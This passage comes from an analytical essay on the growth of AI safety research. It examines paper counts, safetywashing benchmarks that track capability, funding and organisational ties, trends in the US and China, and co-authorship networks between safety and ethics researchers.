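4. If the whole kept its share while one part gained nearly six percentage points, the other parts must have lost nearly six.
5. The researchers in the other parts did not leave. They carried on with much the same work and began to call it safety.

The evidence supports the first premise reasonably well. Dividing Stanford HAI's totals for responsible AI papers by the number of papers at the six conferences it covers gives 9.0% for 2020 and 9.5% for 2025. Both shares are a little above 8% because the six include two ethics conferences, where most papers are about responsible AI.

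The fourth premise is the first problem, because the other parts of responsible AI didn't shrink. Stanford HAI's figures for privacy, fairness and transparency add up to 6.6% of papers in 2020 and 7.0% in 2025, counting a paper twice if it belongs to two of them. Silva and Oduro likewise found that ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of papers at the ten conferences they studied. Its share did fall at the machine learning and language conferences, to 4.2% in 2025, but a subject that small couldn't have supplied six percentage points of growth without disappearing.

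If the other parts held steady and safety gained six points, the total should have risen. It didn't, which suggests that safety did not gain six points and that Stanford HAI didn't count much of the new safety research.

Stanford HAI's keyword list makes this plausible because it lacks "alignment", "jailbreak" and "RLHF", the usual abbreviation for training a model on human feedback. Papers on interpretability and machine unlearning can count toward the 8%, but under transparency and privacy respectively.

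That filing makes it hard to compare the 744 narrow safety papers at three conferences in 2025 directly with Stanford HAI's 641 on security and safety at six. If 28% of the 744 were on interpretability, as in the count as a whole, only about 535 would belong under Stanford HAI's heading. That is fewer than 641, so the higher count of 744 does not prove that the keywords miss a lot of papers.

Comparing the totals avoids the problem, because a paper counts toward the total whichever heading it goes under. In Silva and Oduro's count, ethics and safety papers together rose from 5.1% of all papers in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025. Stanford HAI's total, which also includes much reliability research, was about four percentage points higher than theirs in 2020 but about three points lower in 2025.

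So the keywords probably miss at least three percentage points of papers, and more if they still catch reliability research as they did in 2020. The size of the gap is uncertain because Silva and Oduro include language processing conferences and Stanford HAI does not. Even so, an outdated keyword list explains the flat 8% better than relabelling does.

The fifth premise would need separate evidence even if the others were true. One subject can shrink while another grows because some researchers leave the first and different ones enter the second. Showing relabelling would require following the same researchers and finding that their work had stayed the same.

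### How much could be substitution or relabelling

The more serious alternative to new work is substitution, in which existing researchers switch topics. Stanford HAI puts "adversarial attack" and "red teaming" in the same category, so a researcher who moved from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots would stay in it. That category's share of papers rose only about 1.3-fold from 2020 to 2025. Missing search terms must explain some of the difference between this rise and the narrow counts, but researchers switching topics would produce the same pattern.

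A rough limit on this comes from treating every paper on attacks, defences, tests and constraints as substitution and discarding it. In Silva and Oduro's data, that leaves about 28 papers in 2020 (0.4% of the total) and about 510 in 2025 (2.5%). The share still rises about sixfold, compared with 13-fold when those papers are included. The 2020 count is so small that, given chance variation, the rise could be anywhere from fourfold to tenfold.

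Most of what remains is interpretability, some of which is also older research under a new label. One of the influential papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review introduced concept activation vectors, which locate a human idea such as "striped" in the internal activity of an image network. Researchers now look for ideas inside language models in related ways, so the sixfold figure doesn't measure purely new work.

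A better check would be whether the reliability class lost share as safety gained it, which anyone with either project's labels could test. A fall of several percentage points would suggest that much of safety's growth was substitution or relabelling.

The papers that Silva and Oduro's confirmation stage removed for treating safety as a side note made up a steady 1.5 to 2% of all accepted papers. If the growth in safety papers had come mainly from authors relabelling such work by making safety its stated goal, that share should have fallen. The steady share is at most suggestive evidence against relabelling, because new papers with safety as a side note may have replaced the relabelled ones.

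The abstracts also contain less self-promotion than one might expect. Silva and Oduro report that 37% of safety papers describe no harm, though an author who wanted credit for working on safety would usually name one. Many of these papers probably count as safety research because of the classifier's rules, whether or not their authors would call them that.

### Benchmarks that track capability

Ren and colleagues studied a related problem. A researcher can sincerely work on something called safety, and improve the standard measure of it, when all that has improved is the model's general ability. They call it safetywashing when people present such improvements as progress on safety. Their test has three steps:

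1. Take 26 chatbots and their scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. Put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model, and rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the first principal component, *PC*₁, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's result on this combination is its capabilities score. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chatbots.
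3. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by a safety benchmark, and calculate how well the rankings match.

In symbols, for model *i*:

$$\text{score}_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i,\qquad \text{capabilities correlation}=\rho\,(\text{score},\ \text{safety benchmark})$$

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and negative if more capable models tend to be less safe. Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40% as low. For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

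| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering expert science questions (for scalable oversight) | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting GCG attacks | HarmBench | −28.4% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ | −37.3% |
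| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with model capability. TruthfulQA scores, for example, correlated with capability more strongly than the capability benchmarks typically correlated with one another, so a developer could get a higher TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model.

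The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. If *p* is the fraction of answers that are right among those given with confidence *c*, the score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier}=E\big[(p-c)^2\big]+E\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

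Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time. The first part is zero for both, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.05. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chatbots, while a metric based on the first part alone had a 20.1% correlation.

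A benchmark that tracks capability can still be useful. If researchers apply two training methods to the same model, a difference in Brier score may well reflect calibration. Ren and colleagues accept this but say that researchers tend to become less careful about such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. The relationship between safety and capability within one model can also differ from the one across models. Stanford HAI describes research in which making a model safer reduced its accuracy, though the correlation for TruthfulQA might suggest the opposite.

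Some of the paper's authors also helped create WMDP and HarmBench, which do well by its standard. But ETHICS, another benchmark from the same circle of researchers, does badly, so the standard isn't simply self-serving.

Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing arises in three ways: people assume that anything from a well-known safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work to suit grantmakers. These explanations are plausible, but the study measured benchmarks, not papers, so it does not estimate how many papers each one affects.

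The subject breakdown gives a crude upper limit on how much of the safety count could be capability research under a new label. The benchmarks that tracked capability most closely belong largely to alignment training and scalable oversight, which make up 27% of the three-conference count. Benchmarks for jailbreaks and other attacks that adapt to the model mostly did not track capability closely, and Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks. Silva and Oduro cite that study as a reason for keeping general gains in reliability out of their safety class, so their count should already exclude some of the research that Ren and colleagues criticise. If every paper on alignment training and scalable oversight were about capability, and 2026 had the same mix of subjects as the whole count, safety's share that year would be about 6% instead of 8.3%.

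## Who writes and funds the papers

About a quarter of the safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have a recorded tie to the **safety ecosystem**, meaning the organisations, training programmes and funders whose stated purpose includes AI safety. A tie can be an author who works at one of these organisations, or an acknowledgement of money or training from one of them. The share of safety papers with a tie fell from five of nine in 2019 to about one in six in 2026.

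These figures come from the three-conference count. Its compilers retrieved the full text of about 2,300 of the 2,328 safety papers and found ties in about 600.

### Leading a paper, co-authoring it and being thanked

Authors list their institutions on a paper's first page. They thank funders, programmes and colleagues in the acknowledgments, usually near the end. The version that reviewers see has neither, because review is anonymous, so the compilers needed the final version. They couldn't retrieve 45 papers from ICML 2026 because the authors had changed the titles since submission. The search for ties had three steps:

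1. A program searched the first page and the acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders.
2. A language model read each match and decided whether it was an affiliation, an acknowledgment or only a mention. An abstract about attacks on OpenAI's chatbots, for example, mentions the company without showing any tie to it.
3. The model then chose a lead organisation, the one that had presumably run the project.

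A company counts as a paper's lead only if its own researchers led it, so one Google DeepMind author on a university team isn't enough. A fellowship programme counts as the lead even if it appears only in the acknowledgments.

Suppose a doctoral student writes a paper during a MATS fellowship, with a Google DeepMind mentor as co-author, and acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy. The paper appears in three tallies, with MATS as the lead organization, Google DeepMind as an affiliation and Open Philanthropy as a funder, but it counts only once among the 600 papers.

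No organisation dominates the field. MATS, which its co-executive director Ryan Kidd says now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, leads the most safety papers, with 48. Mila, a large academic AI institute in Montreal, leads 46, and Google DeepMind leads 42. Together the three lead only 6% of the safety papers.

Counting every paper with an affiliated author changes the order. Google DeepMind then has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Google DeepMind researchers lead about two in five of the papers they help write and are co-authors or mentors on the rest.

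A few different decisions about which organisation to credit could change the ranking by lead organisation, since the totals are 48, 46 and 42. The compilers deliberately applied looser rules to organisations that aren't companies, so Mila got credit for some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored.

The list also defines the ecosystem broadly. It includes Mila and Google DeepMind, which work on all kinds of AI, so any safety paper from either has a tie, even if its authors have nothing to do with a safety team. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic alone account for between 107 and 232 of the 600 papers, depending on how many papers list more than one of them.

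### Funders

Authors credit Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, which is 5% of all the safety papers and a fifth of those with a tie. The next most credited philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund (10 papers), which gives grants to individuals and small projects, and the Future of Life Institute (8 papers), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

Acknowledgments probably make funding look more concentrated than it is. Public records of AI safety grants cover more than 700 funders, 4,500 grants and $2.8 billion since 2003. Much of this money pays for other work, such as policy, but some supports conference papers indirectly. For example, a fellow may thank a fellowship programme without naming its donors.

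The tally also covers only funders on the list. A national science agency that funds a university laboratory doesn't normally count as part of the safety ecosystem, even if the laboratory works on jailbreaks. Companies are rarely listed as funders of their own employees' research, since the authors' affiliation already shows who paid. As authors start to thank Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving, a search for only the old name would miss their papers.

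### The ecosystem's falling share

The compilers say the ecosystem's share of safety papers is shrinking slightly, but their totals imply a much steeper fall. The middle row of the table is the total of about 600 papers minus the papers from 2019 and 2026.

| Years | Safety papers searched | With a recorded tie | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 2020–2025 | about 1,320 | about 445 | 34% |
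| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 954 | 150 | 16% |

The 2019 share is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 21% to 86%, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If the true share in 2019 had been 16%, five or more of the nine papers would have had a tie less than 1% of the time.

Papers with a tie rose from 5 to 150, and papers without one rose from 4 to 804. The share of the added papers with no recorded tie is therefore

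$$\frac{804-4}{954-9}=\frac{800}{945}\approx 85\%$$

The ecosystem's output of safety papers has grown much faster than the conferences. Safety papers with a tie to the ecosystem rose from 0.19% of all accepted papers in 2019 to 1.25% in 2026, nearly a sevenfold increase. The share of safety papers without a tie grew even faster over the same period, from 0.15% to 6.7%.

None of this shows how many papers the ecosystem caused. For example, some authors with no tie to the ecosystem may have taken up the subject because of earlier work it funded.

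### Ties that the search misses

The compilers call their figures a lower bound and estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. If they missed 10% of the ties in 2026, the true number is about 167 instead of 150, and 83% of the added papers have no tie instead of 85%. Even if all 45 missing ICML papers had a tie, the ecosystem's share in 2026 would rise only to about 20%.

The share of papers with a tie was 34% in 2020–2025. For it to have stayed there in 2026, about 320 of that year's papers would need a tie, and the search would have to have missed more than half of them while missing few in earlier years.

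That is less far-fetched than it sounds, because the 10% estimate concerns affiliations, and some connections to the ecosystem leave no trace in the paper:

- A former fellow who now works at a university usually lists only the university.
- A researcher at a safety organisation may suggest the idea or comment on drafts without becoming a co-author.
- A new or small organisation may not be on the list.
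- Authors may thank a mentor deep in an appendix, beyond the part of the text that the program searched.

Former fellows probably affect the trend most. There were very few in 2019, and training programmes produce more every year, so the number of hidden ties should grow over time, which makes the fall in the ecosystem's share look larger than it is. Checking the names on the 2026 papers against the programmes' lists of past participants would show how much larger.

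Kidd advised someone who had collected about 200 safety papers to add those listed on safety organisations' websites, and guessed that this would bring the total to 400 or 500. Comparing such lists with the 600 papers would give a direct estimate of how many ties the search misses, at least for organisations that keep good records.

### Authors who publish once

If most of the growth comes from outside the ecosystem, it matters whether the newcomers stay. *Mind the Gap!* has the best available figures. Its dataset for 2020–2025 includes 20,690 authors, of whom 4,564 (22%) have two or more papers in it. Because the dataset includes papers on AI ethics, the table separates authors by the keywords their papers matched.

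| Keywords in the author's papers | Authors | With two or more papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 9,634 | 1,233 | 13% |
| Ethics only | 7,264 | 1,003 | 14% |
| Both | 3,792 | 2,328 | 61% |
| All authors | 20,690 | 4,564 | 22% |

The figure for authors with both kinds of keyword is high partly because someone with many papers has more chances to match a term from each list, and so to leave the "safety only" group. The 13% for safety authors is therefore too low.

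There are 13,426 authors with at least one safety-keyword paper. Between 1,233 and 3,561 of them (9% to 27%) wrote two or more such papers during the period. The upper limit excludes authors who have only one paper of any kind.

Even 27% could understate how many authors stay, because recent newcomers have had no time to return. Suppose 1,000 people publish their first safety paper in 2023, 2,000 in 2024 and 4,000 in 2025, and 40% of each group publish a second one the following year. By the end of 2025, only 1,200 of the 7,000, or 17%, would have returned. The dataset also lacks NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025, so it misses anyone who returned only at those conferences.

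Authors who appear only once may still be doing research. Many are probably machine learning researchers who publish every year on other subjects and wrote one paper that fell under safety or ethics. A comparison with another fast-growing subject would show whether safety has unusually many authors who appear only once.

### China and the United States

The three-conference count has no breakdown by country. Stanford HAI publishes a country breakdown for papers on responsible AI, a broader subject, at six conferences. In that count, China overtook the United States in a single year.

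The figures for 2024 differ between editions. The table includes those that Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) first gave.

| | 2024, first published | 2024, as revised | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| All responsible AI papers | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

China's output rose 2.5-fold in a year while the American figure halved, and the total grew by 19%. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications generally. That lead can't explain the timing, because China already published the most AI research a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025).

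A change of method probably explains part of the reversal. The revised figures for 2024 are 18% higher for the United States and 20% higher for China, even though the total number of papers is the same. Stanford HAI must therefore have changed either its data on authors' locations or its rule for assigning papers to countries. The appendix to the 2026 edition doesn't explain that rule.

Stanford HAI also changed how it selects papers. For the 2025 edition, people checked the papers that matched its keywords. For the 2026 edition, a language model did part of that work. This change is a less likely cause, because it would have had to remove hundreds of American papers and add hundreds of Chinese ones while barely changing the total.

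As a separate check, ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024 and 6,772 with a Chinese one. But annual output grew faster in China, by 365% compared with 66% in the United States. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, these figures imply about 2,500 American and 2,100 Chinese articles in 2024. At the same rates, China would pass the United States a year later, with roughly 2,900 articles to 2,800.

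So China could plausibly have overtaken the United States in about 2025. A much less plausible change is that the United States went from more than twice China's output to less than half of it within a year. Either the 2024 figures overstate the American lead or the 2025 figures overstate the Chinese one. Assigning both years' papers to countries by the same rule would settle the question.

American work is still more influential as measured by citations, with 30% of the most highly cited safety articles in ETO's data compared with China's 16%. However, older articles have had more time to be cited, and a larger share of Chinese articles are recent.

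China's rise may also help explain the ecosystem's falling share. The organisations that lead or fund the most papers with a tie are in North America and Britain. If Chinese universities write a growing part of the safety literature, the number of papers without a recorded tie will rise even if nothing changes elsewhere.

### Companies and universities

Universities dominate safety research under ETO's broad definition. Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles from 2019 to 2024 (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). Only two of the ten most productive organisations are companies. The ten most productive companies together appear on at most 1,787 articles, or about 3% of the world total.

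Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) studied AI research as a whole, using a language model to classify the authors' institutions on 44,832 preprints from 2025 in the AI section of arXiv, the main preprint server in computer science. Of these, 18,335 came only from universities and other academic institutions, 2,594 only from companies and 7,441 from both. The model couldn't classify the other 16,462.

Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of the unclassified papers from each year by hand. In the 2025 sample, 62% were academic and 30% mixed, which leaves 8% from companies alone. Dividing all the unclassified papers in those proportions gives this estimate for 2025:

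| Authors' institutions | Share of AI preprints |
|---|---|
| Academic only | 64% |
| Academic and company | 28% |
| Company only | 9% |

About 36% of AI preprints therefore have an author from a company, give or take five percentage points because the hand-checked sample is small. The same calculation for 2021 gives about 35%, so the share hardly changed during the LLM surge.

No figure comparable to the 36% exists for safety papers at the three conferences. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on between 5% and 10% of them, but their share leaves out every other company, including Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba, which are all among the ten most productive in ETO's data. Comparing that range with the 36% therefore doesn't show that companies neglect safety. Companies can also influence safety research without writing many papers, because they built nearly 90% of the notable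 AI models of 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and safety researchers elsewhere often study those models.

Running Maganur and Kejriwal's classifier on the 2,328 safety papers would give a fairer comparison, but the classifier would need a category for nonprofits. When an affiliation is unclear, it uses authors' email addresses, treating ".edu" as academic and ".com" or ".ai" as a company, but it may leave ".org" unclassified. Many safety organisations are nonprofits, so the classifier could miss one of the main ways safety differs from the rest of AI research.

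## Who cites and works with whom

Articles on AI safety receive more citations than AI articles in general, and safety researchers work with each other far more than with researchers in AI ethics. Both differences are probably real but smaller than the best-known figures suggest. Checking whether newcomers to safety cite its founding papers would reveal more about how the field grew, but nobody seems to have done this.

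A citation shows that an author knew of a work and wanted to connect it with their own. Sometimes the author built on the cited work, for example by borrowing a method, but authors also cite papers to criticise them or to fill out an introduction. Citation counts therefore measure how much attention a work receives better than how much others build on it. To find out what a paper builds on, one has to look at which works it cites and why.

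Co-authorship is better evidence of contact than citation is, because people who write a paper together have usually worked on the same question for months. It is weaker evidence of separation, since researchers who never collaborate may still read each other's work closely. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship for *Mind the Gap!* partly because citations are noisy and go in one direction. For example, a student can cite a famous researcher who doesn't know the student exists.

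### Why raw citation counts mislead

Older papers have had more time to collect citations, which puts safety at a disadvantage because so many of its papers are recent. But growth in a field raises the number of citations per paper. If every paper cites ten from the previous year in its own field, papers in a field of constant size get ten citations each on average, while papers of the same quality in a field growing by 50% a year get 15.

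A few papers also receive a large share of all citations. Ma and colleagues found that ICLR papers from 2014 to 2024 had an average of 230 citations but a median of 35. They also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper has nearly all of them. It was usually between 0.6 and 0.8 at the seven conferences they studied.

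One missing paper can therefore change a ranking. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, dividing each paper's citations among its authors' institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the universities, but only Google DeepMind also had more papers on these topics than any of them.

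The data show 17,709 citations for OpenAI's generative AI papers, but that total leaves out citations of one paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, on training language models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, which would raise the total by 73%. Many of the people citing it presumably wanted to make models more useful, so even a correct total would be a poor measure of interest in safety.

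### How often other researchers cite safety articles

ETO found that safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had 33 citations on average, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. In ETO's update for 2018–2023, the figures were 28 and 16. Because ETO defines safety broadly, these averages are weak evidence about safety research in the narrow sense. They also probably omit some of the papers that set out the field's problems, since ETO doesn't count research agendas.

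The current edition covers 2019–2024. The table gives citations per article for the nine countries in the top ten both for safety and for AI as a whole.

| Country | Safety articles | All AI articles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | 1.4 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | 1.1 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| Canada | 39.8 | 30.0 | 1.3 |
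| France | 32.0 | 22.0 | 1.5 |
| Italy | 25.5 | 22.5 | 1.1 |
| Japan | 26.9 | 13.9 | 1.9 |

Safety articles average more citations than AI articles in all nine countries, but in eight of them the ratio is well below the twofold difference in ETO's first study. Across the nine, safety articles average about 38 citations and AI articles 24, a ratio of 1.6. About a quarter of this gap comes from where the authors work. American articles tend to get more citations than Chinese or Indian ones, and they make up a larger share of safety articles than of AI articles. If AI articles came from the same mix of countries as safety articles, they would average about 27 citations, and the ratio would be 1.4. These figures are rough because an article with authors in two countries counts in both.

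Safety articles' citation advantage over AI articles in general sometimes disappears within a single institution. Tsinghua University's safety articles average 56.5 citations, hardly more than the 52.4 for all its AI articles. Of the nine companies on both of ETO's lists, five average fewer citations per safety article than per AI article. Part of the overall advantage therefore probably comes from well-known institutions writing a larger share of safety articles than of AI articles in general.

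Even without the most-cited articles, safety articles average more citations than AI articles, at least under a broad definition of safety. ETO also gives figures for the tenth of articles with the most citations in each publication year. In China, these make up about 13% of both safety articles and AI articles, so one can leave them out of both groups and compare the rest. The remaining safety articles average 14.2 citations and the remaining AI articles 8.5, a ratio of 1.7.

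### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller used the 6,442 papers in their dataset to draw a network in which each point is an author and a line joins two authors who have written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper, who would have made the network too sparse to analyse. They labelled the remaining 4,564 authors by keywords, as they had labelled papers. About half had keywords from both lists and were labelled mixed.

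**Homophily** is the fraction of collaborations that join researchers of the same group. If *E* is the number of collaborations between two kinds of author, with *S* for safety and *E* for ethics in the subscripts, then

$$H=\frac{E_{SS}+E_{EE}}{E_{SS}+E_{EE}+E_{SE}}$$

Roytburg and Miller found that homophily, the tendency to collaborate within one's own field, was 83.1%. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. For ethics researchers, the figure was 68.2%.

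They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but the calculation must also include people who have published on both. Someone with only safety papers and someone with only ethics papers can't have written a paper together, so a network of such people would have a homophily of 100%.

The percentages suggest that Roytburg and Miller put every mixed author in either the safety group or the ethics group, because the figures fit together if they did. For every collaboration between the groups, there are 0.735/0.265, or 2.77, within safety and 0.682/0.318, or 2.14, within ethics. That makes 4.92 within the groups for each one between them, so 83.1% of collaborations are within a group. Since so many authors had worked on both subjects to some degree, the two groups are less distinct than the description implies.

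### What chance would produce

A homophily of 83.1% means little without knowing what it would be if subject made no difference. Roytburg and Miller used two null models, which are imitations of the data with the effect of interest removed. They ran each one 1,000 times:

- **Label shuffling** keeps all the authors and collaborations but deals out the labels at random. It shows what the network would look like if an author's subject had nothing to do with their position in it.
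- **Degree-preserving rewiring** keeps the number of collaborators each author has but chooses those collaborators at random. It shows how much of a result comes simply from some authors having many more collaborators than others.

Homophily was significantly higher than in either model. Based on the percentages above, safety authors account for about 55% of the places in all collaborations and ethics authors for 45%, so random pairing would give a homophily of roughly 0.55² + 0.45², or 51%.

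However, the method itself produces some of the difference between 51% and 83%, because authors get their labels from their papers and co-authors share at least one paper. Two people whose only papers are two they wrote together will always have the same label. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between shared papers and shared labels, so the null model can't correct for it. A fairer test would label the two authors in each pair using only the papers they did not write together.

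Roytburg and Miller also looked at who connects the two groups. They paired safety researchers with ethics researchers, found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each pair, and counted how many of these chains passed through the researchers with the most collaborators.

| Share of shortest paths between safety and ethics | Observed | Labels shuffled | Collaborations rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
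| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the paths between safety and ethics researchers, mostly because they are hubs for the whole network and would connect almost any two groups in it. When the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, the same authors still lie on 52.9% of the paths. The difference of 5.1 percentage points is statistically significant (*p* < 0.01), but it is the only part of the 58.0% that depends on who works on safety and who works on ethics. For the top 5% of authors, the difference is only 1.7 points.

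The rewired network separates two other causes. Unequal numbers of collaborators alone can produce 38.3%. The next 14.6 points, up to 52.9%, come from how real researchers form teams, which has nothing to do with this particular divide.

The null models don't support Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connection between the fields is extremely fragile. The two base this claim on how quickly paths through top authors disappear when those authors are removed from the network. Removing 200 authors cuts the share of paths through the top 5% by 37 points in the real network, but by 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired collaborations. Much of the fall is automatic, since most of the 200 belong to the top 5%.

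The distances between researchers show a similarly modest divide. In 16.9% of pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, the two are within five steps of each other in the network, compared with 21.5% if the labels are random. The figure is 23.6% for two safety researchers and 15.0% for two ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

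The 21.5% may also be too high a baseline. Shuffling labels only among authors with one kind of keyword should give roughly 18.6%, which is the average of the three observed figures weighted by the number of pairs of such authors. The 21.5% is probably higher because that shuffle included mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and more collaborators. Compared with 18.6%, the shortfall for pairs from different fields is 1.7 points instead of 4.6. By seven steps, the difference between pairs in different fields and pairs in the same field is no longer statistically significant.

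Researchers in safety and ethics mostly choose collaborators from their own field, but the wider network connects the two groups almost as well as it connects people within each field. Their papers have less in common. Silva and Oduro found that direct harm to society comes up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers.

### Safety researchers and everyone else

Collaboration between safety researchers and the rest of machine learning is a more useful measure of recognition, because safety could be cut off from ethics and still be a normal part of the larger field. *Mind the Gap!* can't test this because its network contains only papers on safety or ethics. A follow-up study could add the other papers from the same conferences and measure how often safety authors collaborate with people who have never published on safety.

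*What holds AI safety together?* examines co-authorship between institutions in 200 safety papers and reports an assortativity of 0.087. Assortativity is homophily corrected for chance, where 0 means that groups mix at random and 1 means that they never mix. So universities, companies and nonprofits seem to work together quite freely. The 83.1% homophily for safety and ethics would be about 0.66 on this scale, although some of that results from the method.

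The study also found Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind more insular than universities and nonprofits. Strauss and colleagues similarly found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies they studied and universities. Yet in the three-conference count, Google DeepMind researchers appear on 65 safety papers that the company did not lead. The difference may come from how the papers were chosen. The 200 papers were meant to represent what practitioners see as the canon, and the compilers found them by starting with landmark papers and following prominent researchers and web forums. This would favour well-connected authors and companies' own major projects over a student's conference paper with a company mentor.

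### Whether newcomers cite the founding agendas

Most of the growth in safety papers comes from authors with no recorded tie to the safety ecosystem. Their reference lists could show whether they see themselves as joining an existing field, and two research agendas are natural citations to look for first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) dealt with accidents, in which a system built for one purpose does something harmful that its designers didn't expect. It drew on about 170 earlier papers, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) revised and expanded the list of problems, adding ones such as abilities that emerge unexpectedly in large pretrained models.

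The test would have three steps:

1. Collect the reference lists of safety papers with no recorded tie to the ecosystem. There were 804 of these in 2026, and a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate a percentage to within about five points.
2. Record whether each paper cites either agenda, or a similar one, and whether it cites recent papers on language models.
3. Do the same for safety papers with a tie to the ecosystem and for language-model papers on other subjects.

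If outsiders cite the agendas about as often as insiders do, they probably know the field's history and see their work as part of it. If outsiders cite the agendas no more often than other language-model researchers do, they more likely came to safety through working on language models. Either result would be evidence about recognition, but it wouldn't show what caused anyone to write a paper.

A missing citation would be hard to interpret. An outsider might cite only a recent jailbreak paper that took the problem from *Unsolved Problems*. Following the references a step further could reveal such indirect influence, but almost any two machine learning papers are connected after a few steps, so the comparison with other language-model papers would matter even more. Researchers also stop citing the source of an idea once everyone knows it, so a fall in citations to *Concrete Problems* could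 mean either that its ideas had been forgotten or that they had become common knowledge.

The presence of a citation can mislead too. Many papers cite a well-known agenda in their first sentence to show that a problem is important, then never mention it again. Recording where each citation appears in a paper would help separate these from citations of work that the paper builds on.

No published study seems to have run this test, so the evidence on intellectual debt is thin. The three-conference count lists citation networks as possible future work. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) collected the alignment literature, grouped it into subfields, and found that it was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. But grouping research into subfields doesn't show what outsiders cite.

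The closest attempt is *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used a map of science that groups papers by citation links, and found eight clusters with a significant amount of work on robustness, interpretability or reward learning (teaching a system what people want instead of specifying it in advance). The eight clusters contained about 15,000 papers, out of 1.9 million in nearly 2,000 AI clusters.

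The split into eight clusters is only weak evidence that the branches of safety cite their own literature more than each other's. The average AI cluster has only about 950 papers, so the method would probably divide any subject of 15,000 papers into several clusters. The map also doesn't distinguish insiders from outsiders, and it predates the LLM surge. The clusters cannot show whether the founding papers or events such as the Asilomar conference on AI drove the growth, a question Acharya (2022) raised in a summary of the work.

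## Field-building or language models: two explanations of the growth

The LLM surge was probably the larger immediate cause of the growth in safety papers after 2022. Papers on language models multiplied almost as fast as safety papers, and much of the new safety work dealt with problems that companies had to solve for their chatbots. But field-builders had described some of those problems years earlier, and researchers worried about AI risk helped develop the training method that made chatbots useful. The existing data aren't enough to say confidently how much each contributed.

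### The case for field-building

The argument for field-building runs as follows:

1. Before chatbots became popular, a machine learning researcher had little professional reason to work on misalignment or misuse.
2. Field-builders gave some researchers a reason by publishing lists of problems and paying for salaries, training and computing.
3. Those researchers wrote safety papers that they would not otherwise have written.
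4. Other researchers took up the same problems, because the first papers had made the subject respectable and supplied methods to copy.
5. Field-building therefore caused most of the growth, either directly or through the people who followed.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, because about 85% of the papers added between 2019 and 2026 have no recorded tie to the safety ecosystem.

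Outside observers agree that the effort was deliberate and well connected. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2023) describes a community that grew from the early 2000s and sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It says that large donations had begun to reach academic research groups, and that the community's members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. The study covers how the community recruits people and forms its beliefs, so it supports the second premise much more than the third or fourth.

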